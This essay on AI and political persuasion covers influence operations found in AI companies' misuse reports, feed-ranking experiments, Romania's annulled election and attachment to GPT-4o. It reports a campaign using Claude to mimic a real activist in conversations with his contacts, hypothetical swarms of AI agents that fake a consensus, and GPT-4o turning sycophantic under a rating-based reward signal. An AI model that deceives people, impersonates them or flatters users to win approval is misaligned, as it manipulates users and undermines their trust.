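Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a statistical model assigns to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one that mixes many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, the score measures the mix within each article, so the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics.

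To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers surveyed 880 Americans on ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site about equally credible either way. AI seems to have helped the operators produce much more without making the articles noticeably more or less convincing.

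This probably contributed little to the site's greatest success, a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated it, including members of the US Congress. It was one of a dozen or so invented stories that the network had carefully prepared. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look real. They didn't measure whether the yacht story changed anyone's opinion of Zelensky or of aid to Ukraine.

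### What the AI companies found

AI companies can catch a campaign earlier, because the operators use the companies' models to plan it and write the material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently changed political sides depending on who was paying. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. In September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

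Anthropic and OpenAI both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it persuades people. The scale runs from 1 (confined to one community on one platform) to 6. The table compares LKM's campaign with two others from Anthropic's report and one each from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

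| Who ran it | Main use of AI | Reach on the Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a Chinese contractor for provincial governments | Comments and images blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills | 1: little or no engagement |
| LKM Company, France | Articles for 70 fake news sites | 2: little visible engagement |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | 2: no sign that real communities took it up |
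| Operators in Russia | Posts promoting a supposed expert institute that rated countries' "sovereignty" | Low 3: few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station | 4: daily FM broadcasts |

The radio station did best because it already had a way to reach listeners. Across all nine of its cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. One explanation, given in AI Snake Oil's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, is that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The 78 cases all came from elections in 2024. In half of them, nobody had used AI to deceive, and the deceptive content in the other half would have been cheap to make without AI.

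The companies' reports may make covert campaigns look weaker than they are. Anthropic shut several down before they could build an audience, and it can't see what operators do with the material outside its service. Campaigns that run on freely downloadable models don't appear in these reports at all, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind. Covert networks can reach large audiences. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2026 that deceptive networks had reached millions of people during the 2020 US elections.

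None of the company reports measured changes in opinion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes a rare attempt to do so, from before language models were in wide use. Christopher Bail and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency with users who hadn't, and found no substantial effects on their political opinions, their feelings about the other party or their political activity on Twitter. Users chose whether to interact with the accounts, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

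### Do people discount messages they distrust?

Campaigns presumably hide their origins because they expect people to discount a message from a foreign government or a machine. But people mostly don't seem to discount messages from machines, at least when the message is an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

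The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a similar margin of error. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so few had overlooked it.

The experiment doesn't rule out that an AI label makes messages slightly less persuasive, and older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. It also gave people few reasons to distrust the AI. The issues were fairly obscure and not very partisan, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and the label described the AI as an expert. Some studies have found that people judge an argument less persuasive when they think AI wrote it, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*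 (2024). But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't necessarily predict how much it changes their views.

Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Ryan Leverenz, a Texan programmer who spoke to NHPR about AI-made advertisements in the midterms, remembered thinking they were clearly fake but couldn't remember any details.

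Warnings can work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which brief AI-literacy warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The warnings didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI. People can therefore partly resist AI persuasion when prompted. The people running a covert campaign won't warn their targets, so somebody else has to notice the campaign or warn everyone in advance.

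Naming a government as the source may not help much either. In a Twitter experiment reported by Nyhan and colleagues in 2025, tagging accounts as state media didn't affect how accurate people thought the accounts' tweets were.

The best way around distrust is probably to use the identity of someone people already trust. Anthropic linked one campaign in its report to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. This is closer to persuasion by a friend than anything in the experiments with strangers, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it changed anyone's mind.

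Wack and colleagues point out that a campaign that only wants to flood a conversation doesn't need to be credible. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects AI to do more harm by gradually eroding trust in institutions than by swinging elections. Distrust helps a campaign that aims to weaken a government or discredit a vote, but it is much less useful to someone who needs supporters of their own.

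### How rival messages cancel

Suppose two campaigns try to influence the same vote. Each moves the people it reaches 10 percentage points towards its side. One reaches 30% of voters and the other reaches 20%.

net shift = (10 × 0.30) − (10 × 0.20) = 3 − 2 = 1 pp

The larger campaign gains 1 point, but the same messages would have gained it 3 if its rival had sent none. If both had reached the same share of voters, neither would have gained anything, however persuasive their messages were.

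If both campaigns adopt an AI that doubles the effect of each message, the larger one's gain also doubles, to 2 points. When the two sides are equally persuasive, the formula simplifies to:

net shift = effect × (larger reach − smaller reach)

A superhuman persuader that everyone can buy would therefore favour whichever campaign already has the larger audience. If only the campaign with the smaller audience had the better AI, it would come out ahead by 1 point (20 × 0.20 − 10 × 0.30).

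The shift is much larger when one side monopolises the channel. If a campaign reaches 80% of voters and shuts its rival out completely, the shift is 10 × 0.80 = 8 points. The campaign can also repeat its message as the effect fades, with nobody there to point out its errors. Covert campaigns in open societies rarely have such a monopoly, but governments that control their country's media may come close.

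One message can change how people react to the next, so rival messages don't simply subtract from each other. WashU (2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Participants read an article, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart, that promoted a false rumour about elections, such as one about voter fraud or hacking. On its own, the article raised confidence in the rumour by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale. Other participants first read a short AI-written "pre-bunk", which described the rumour and gave accurate information about it. Their confidence fell slightly, even though they then read the same article.

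The pre-bunk thus more than cancelled the effect of the false article, although the protection was weaker a week later. It addressed the exact claim that came next, whereas a real defender has to guess which rumour will spread or respond after it has started. AI makes it easy to write a pre-bunk for every plausible rumour, but people still have to read them.

Competition weakens accurate messages too. Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported in 2022 that time and sceptical opinion pieces eroded the effects of science coverage on people's beliefs about climate change.

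### Diminishing returns to repetition

A campaign that can produce unlimited text at little cost might try to persuade people by repeating its claims. This works up to a point, because people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Covert campaigns have long exploited this effect by posting the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as CopyPasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines a newer version, in which AI rewords each post so that the repetition is harder to notice.

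Most of the gain from repetition comes early, though. In experiments published in 2021, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief in the statements kept rising with repetition, but by less and less, and the second showing raised it most.

Longer messages also bring diminishing returns. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. In the contest with expert persuaders, each extra claim seemed to add less than the one before.

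Election campaigns in rich democracies may already send so many messages that adding more has little effect. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of Americans for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on people's views of the candidates or on whether they voted. Participants still saw the news and advertisements elsewhere, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of political advertisements on those two platforms.

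Repetition can still be useful for keeping an effect from fading. Suppose somebody has one persuasive conversation a month, each worth 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total after each conversation follows this series:

10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …)

The total is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it can never exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7. A year of monthly conversations would therefore have less than twice the effect of a single one.

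This calculation may be too pessimistic, because about a seventh of AI's effect in the contest with experts remained five to ten months later. If part of each conversation's effect is permanent, the effects could add up over many conversations. But the calculation also assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely because Claude's influence in the quiz experiment declined over just ten questions.

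### Swarms that imitate a consensus

Because of limits like these, some political scientists expect little change. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) think that fears about AI's effects on what people see and believe "are likely to outstrip reality". They expect that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news, that AI will reinforce existing habits more than transform them, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. This forecast comes from a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, but the campaigns documented so far mostly fit it.

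In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of a more ambitious kind of campaign. The group includes Nick Bostrom, who put social manipulation on his list of AI superpowers, and David Rand, a senior researcher on the *Nature* study of voters. A swarm is a group of AI agents that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each agent keeps its own identity and memory, and adapts to how people respond.

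The argument relies on people judging what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think. A swarm could join an online community as hundreds of apparently independent members, each with a different history and style. Real members might then start to see a fringe view as normal. Some would adopt it, and others would stop arguing against it because they thought they were outnumbered.

If this worked, it would weaken all three limits. People can't discount a source they don't know about, and opponents can't easily answer a campaign they haven't noticed. Repeated messages would look like agreement among many people, which might keep persuading long after repetition from a single source had stopped working. A swarm could also succeed without winning any arguments, just by changing what people think others believe.

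The technology for a basic AI influence campaign exists. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented persona. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they kept more closely to the persona's ideology and produced more extreme content. But the study measured what the models wrote, not how people reacted to it. Olejnik also notes that the personas' consistency could help defenders detect them.

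Real campaigns have started to use some of the same components. The MEK-linked operators shared an AI agent with long-term memory, which could keep producing content without a person directing each session. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from the public. Anthropic concluded that this crude attempt to imitate consensus never reached real people beyond the fake accounts and local influencers involved.

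Neither side has tested whether a swarm changes real people's opinions. What has happened so far better supports Nyhan and colleagues. Schroeder and colleagues argue, with good reason, that the past may be a poor guide because earlier campaigns mostly used AI to write more posts and seldom to join communities and talk to their members. But a plausible mechanism isn't evidence of a large effect, and they themselves call the impact of swarms "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), in which two of the same researchers join new colleagues, applies the argument to Africa, where a number of the campaigns in Anthropic's report had targets. We would learn more from an experiment in which agents spent months in online communities whose members had agreed to take part than from further examples of what models can write.

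A swarm would also need an audience. If hundreds of accounts talk only to each other, nobody else sees the consensus they imitate. The operators have to get into communities that people already read, or get a platform's recommender system to promote their posts. This may be why the software aimed at Malaysia let its users choose how many fake views a target should receive, including one million for the prime minister's account.

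## Social media feeds as influence systems already in use

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X use recommender systems to decide what most of their users see, so a post reaches strangers only if these systems select it. The companies that own the systems have the audience that campaign texts and fake news sites lack. They already influence what people read about politics every day, whether or not they mean to.

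### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens the app, the software gathers a pool of posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely this person is to click on each post, reply to it, watch it to the end, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total first:

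score = (w₁ × P(click)) + (w₂ × P(reply)) + (w₃ × P(watch))

Suppose the videos a feed could show include a local newspaper's video about a hospital budget and a stranger's video accusing a political party of treason.

| | P(click) | P(reply) | P(watch) | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital budget | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Treason | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

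Clicks and completed views keep a weight of 1. When replies have a weight of 2, the hospital video ranks first. Raising that weight to 5 puts the treason video first, even though the videos and the user's likelihood of clicking on, finishing or replying to each one haven't changed. The order switches when the weight on replies passes 4.

Real feeds predict many more actions and add filters for things like spam, but the choice of weights matters in the same way. The European Commission thinks TikTok gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

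A feed-ranking system like this is narrow in much the same sense as AlphaFold. It predicts how likely a user is to take each of a short list of actions on a post, and sorts posts by those predictions. It can't write an argument, and it has no political aim, so it will promote either party, or content unrelated to politics, if people seem likely to engage with it. Other people write the posts, so strictly speaking the system doesn't persuade anybody, but it determines which posts get an audience.

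A feed designed without political aims can still favor one side if that side's posts attract more engagement. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed (newest posts first) for comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

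### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test whether the Facebook and Instagram feeds affected people's politics during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, they moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The switch didn't detectably change their political attitudes or how polarised they were.

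Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced what people saw from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. They also found no change in attitudes, as Andy Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The chronological experiment only tested what happens when people who are used to an algorithm stop using it, so its result doesn't show that feeds have little effect on politics.

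### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts in their feeds. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the ten-day experiment with a browser extension that reordered their feeds before they saw them, without X's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

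After three days of observation, the extension reordered feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group of users, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, chosen to match the user's politics, which increased exposure to such posts by 23%.

The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error (about 2.0 and 2.3 degrees) are almost as large as the effects, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. However, the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted, and ratings given within the feed during the week showed the same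 pattern. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party. The extension also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they later remembered feeling.

### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X users in 2023, when they could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The researchers compared each group with similar users whose feed stayed the same.

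| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Lacked a positive view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

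All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. Switching it on had no effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

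Several hundred participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, to show what the algorithm was promoting. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological one. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, so it's rather surprising that opinions moved to the right. This may be partly because the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, who saw far more conservative content than Democrats did.

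The results in the "on" column are based on about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed. They were slightly older and better educated than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these and got similar results, but couldn't rule out that such people also differ in personality and react differently to an algorithm.

### Why the results differ

The Meta and X experiments both found that switching the algorithm off did not change people's opinions, so they agree more than they first seem to. On X, the group used to test this was three times as large as the group used to test switching the algorithm on, so the experiment should have detected an effect as large as that of switching it on.

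Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Users who tried the algorithm came across conservative activists and followed them. If those users had then gone back to a chronological feed, 60% more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts they found through it. This explanation fits the Meta results well, though nobody has tested it on Facebook or Instagram by switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

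What people had been reading before an experiment probably matters more than how long the experiment lasted. The shortest experiment found a political effect after a week, while the longest found none after three months.

The results also depend on what the researchers changed. The extension removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen because it seemed likely to make people dislike the other party. Switching Facebook to a chronological feed gave people more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and those changes could have cancelled out. X's algorithm changed the mix of hostile posts much less than the extension did, which may be why it altered opinions on current events but not dislike of the other party.

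The timing of a study adds more uncertainty. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would have raised engagement in about a third of the months it examined and lowered it in the rest. If political effects vary as much, results from one summer on X don't reliably predict results from another.

### Many small effects instead of one large one

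A chatbot persuades through what it says in a single conversation, whereas a feed persuades by controlling which posts people see, and each post has very little effect. The X users in the extension experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. Removing 91% of the hostile posts for a week meant each person saw about 107 fewer of them, and it warmed their feelings by 2.1 degrees, or about 0.02 degrees per post removed. The nine-minute chats in the *Science* study moved opinions by 9.4 points, a far larger effect per exposure, although the two scales measure different things.

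Feeds make up for this with reach and repetition. Participants in the extension experiment spent an average of 44 minutes a day looking at X, and nobody had to send them a text and hope for a reply. Decay also matters less, because the feed can replace whatever influence has faded by the next morning. Suppose a platform reaches 30% of 100 million voters and shifts their votes by 2 percentage points:

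100,000,000 × 30% × 2% = 600,000 votes

The generous estimate for Vector's three million campaign texts was 1,750. But the 2 points are an assumption, since neither experiment on X measured votes. The one that measured party loyalty found no change. The closest evidence is an experiment in which people left Facebook altogether before the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving reduced net votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the study's threshold for significance.

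### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, people outside TikTok appear to have used its feed to make a little-known presidential candidate famous. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of the election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23% of the vote. Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence files alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote him. One file described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote, according to *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next*.

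Coordinated accounts can get a video shown to strangers with a burst of activity, without having to persuade anyone, because a recommender system treats early likes and comments as a sign that other people will enjoy it. VSquare describes a network of real users who coordinated on Telegram and Discord, along with paid influencers who were supposed to spread the material further.

On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, ruling that one candidate, whom it didn't name, had improperly received "preferential treatment" (Newsday, 2024). Nearly 48,000 Romanians abroad had already voted in the second round. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* points out that the court didn't show how the irregularities had changed the result or explain why annulment was proportionate. In March 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of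 Europe on constitutional law, said courts should annul a result only when irregularities can be shown to have affected it.

Evidence of a covert operation has grown since then. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general described a network with links to Russia that included more than 2,000 Facebook pages, cloned news sites and AI-generated content. Prosecutors say the network spent a long time building an audience for anti-government material, then switched to supporting Georgescu shortly before the vote. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* reports that TikTok has said it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

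Georgescu declared that his campaign had cost nothing, but President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, says there is clear evidence of substantial spending and that investigators are still tracing it (Știrile ProTV, *Nicuşor Dan, despre raportul privind anularea alegerilor*). Prosecutors have charged Bogdan Peșchir, the alleged main sponsor of the TikTok campaign, with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000. Georgescu is also on trial, in a case that isn't about TikTok, over an alleged plot to turn protests violent after the annulment. He denies the allegation.

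Dan now puts much less weight on Russia when he explains the annulment. In November 2026 he said the court's legal grounds were undisclosed campaign funding, undisclosed promotion and the misuse of social networks. He also suggested that the legal question was settled, although he still hadn't published the full report he had promised, according to Gândul's *Nicușor Dan dă de înțeles că nu va mai prezenta niciun raport*.

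Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign won. It may not have needed many, because the vote was split among 13 candidates. Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, came third with about 19%, so Georgescu would have missed the runoff if he had lost just under 4 points to minor candidates. If the campaign reached 40% of voters, it would have needed to win over about 10% of them to supply those 4 points. That is more than a chatbot arguing for one side achieved in Canada or Poland, but a little-known candidate has more room to gain, and voters saw the videos repeatedly. It seems possible that the campaign put Georgescu in the runoff, but much less likely that it won him most of his support.

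The rerun in May 2025 also suggests that much of the support did not come from TikTok. After the authorities barred Georgescu from standing, George Simion, the leader of the far-right party AUR, won about 41% in the first round and then lost the runoff to Dan by roughly 46% to 54%. Georgescu and Simion together had won about 37% in 2024. TikTok may therefore have had more influence over which far-right candidate people chose than over how many people wanted one. However, anger about the annulment could have raised Simion's vote. In a poll taken shortly after the court's decision, 62% of Romanians called it bad.

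### What an owner could do by changing the weights

The people who promoted Georgescu seem to have needed thousands of accounts to influence TikTok's algorithm, but TikTok's owner could have promoted him by editing a number. Nothing suggests that it did, but the toy example shows how easy it would be. If the company multiplied the treason video's score by 1.3 because it liked the account's politics, the score would rise from 0.42 to 0.55 and beat the hospital video's 0.52, even with the weight on replies still at 2.

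A less obvious method would be to increase the ranking weight of whatever action one side's posts tend to attract. The company could say the change was meant to encourage conversation, and that might be true. The company could also rank the other side's posts so low that few people would see them, leaving little to counter the messages it favored.

The extension experiment was in effect a small trial of this kind of control. Some 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most of the others guessed at changes that hadn't happened. The researchers also found no significant change in how often people visited X or shared or liked posts. An owner might therefore be able to bias a feed considerably before users complained or the company lost money.

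But changing the weights doesn't always change what people see. Facebook has adjusted its ranking several times to favour personal posts over those from publishers and civic pages, including a 2021 update that explicitly aimed to reduce political and civic news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the volume of political posts in people's feeds changed by less than 1%. People still followed the same accounts, and their friends still talked about politics. However, Facebook was trying to reduce politics in general, and an owner who wanted to promote one side would have different options.

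X's algorithm changed which issues people considered important and how they judged current events, mostly among people who already leaned that way, but it didn't turn Democrats into Republicans. These results suggest that such an owner would have limited success winning over a hostile country but could help a leader who already has a following. The effect on views of the investigations into Trump was concentrated among his more loyal supporters, and a leader is harder to remove when his supporters regard any prosecution as illegitimate.

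### What would reveal a tilted feed

Outsiders can detect a feed's general lean fairly easily. Without X's cooperation, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension and fewer than 800 volunteers to show that conservative posts made up 2.5 percentage points more of the political content in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a similar audit, also done without X's cooperation, that compared the news in the two feeds, including its political slant and reliability.

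These audits have limits. Browser extensions record what people read on a computer, but many people use social media mainly on their phones. A bonus that applied only to undecided voters in a few districts would probably not show up in an average across several hundred volunteers. A political lean also doesn't prove intent, since Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Musk owned the company. A sudden change would be much more suspicious, but researchers can detect one only if they are already collecting data when it happens.

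Publishing the code provides limited evidence of how a feed works, because a company can change its weights the next day. Twitter published its code a few months before the 2023 experiment. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform could even change the weights during a study without the researchers knowing. A dated record of every change to the weights, open to independent auditors, would be better evidence, as would a permanent control group like the one Twitter kept.

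The European Union can demand evidence from platforms under its Digital Services Act and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommender system breaks this law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding concerns mental health, not elections. But some proposed remedies, such as testing the algorithm regularly and relying more on what users say they want, would also make it harder to tilt the feed politically. TikTok rejects the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

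The Commission's separate investigation into TikTok and the Romanian election covers the recommender system. It began on 17 December 2024 and was still going in October 2026, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. By then Romania had held its rerun and Dan had been president for more than a year. The threat of a fine might deter an owner in advance, but an investigation this slow can't correct a feed before people vote. Users who distrust an algorithm can immediately switch to a chronological feed where the platform offers one, though they may also have to unfollow the accounts the algorithm led them to.

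## Attachment to GPT-4o and the case for much stronger influence

Some ChatGPT users grieved when OpenAI withdrew a language model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, whereas few people would miss a ranking algorithm. The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they show little about how much a chatbot might influence people who have confided in it every day for a year.

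### OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025 an update made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that post-training makes a model more likely to write the kinds of replies that reward signals score highly. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the new signal favoured agreeable replies and weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

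On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common such feelings were.

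OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In a post reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work was a mistake.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded despite users' protests. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had gained some of GPT-4o's warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep it, since free users had lost access months earlier. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts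 between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts.

### How many users are deeply attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that these shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

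Both estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is deeply attached, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, which would make attachment look almost twice as common as it is. The psychosis figure also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people became delusional because of a chatbot.

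*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It searches real conversations for evidence that a chatbot had distorted the user's beliefs or actions. Distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases. However, these are judgements from transcripts, which can't show what the users would have believed or done without the chatbot.

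### What daily use adds to a single conversation

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. People trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again when its response was sycophantic. Sycophantic responses also raised their rating of how right they were by 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.4 points. These last two effects were much smaller in a separate experiment, in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI.

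The effect may build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study in which people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to no AI at all. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem like more work. This could matter for persuasion, because friends and relatives are usually the ones who talk someone out of a strange new belief.

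Memory lets a chatbot refer back to what a user said months ago, which no persuader in a one-off experiment can do. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general.

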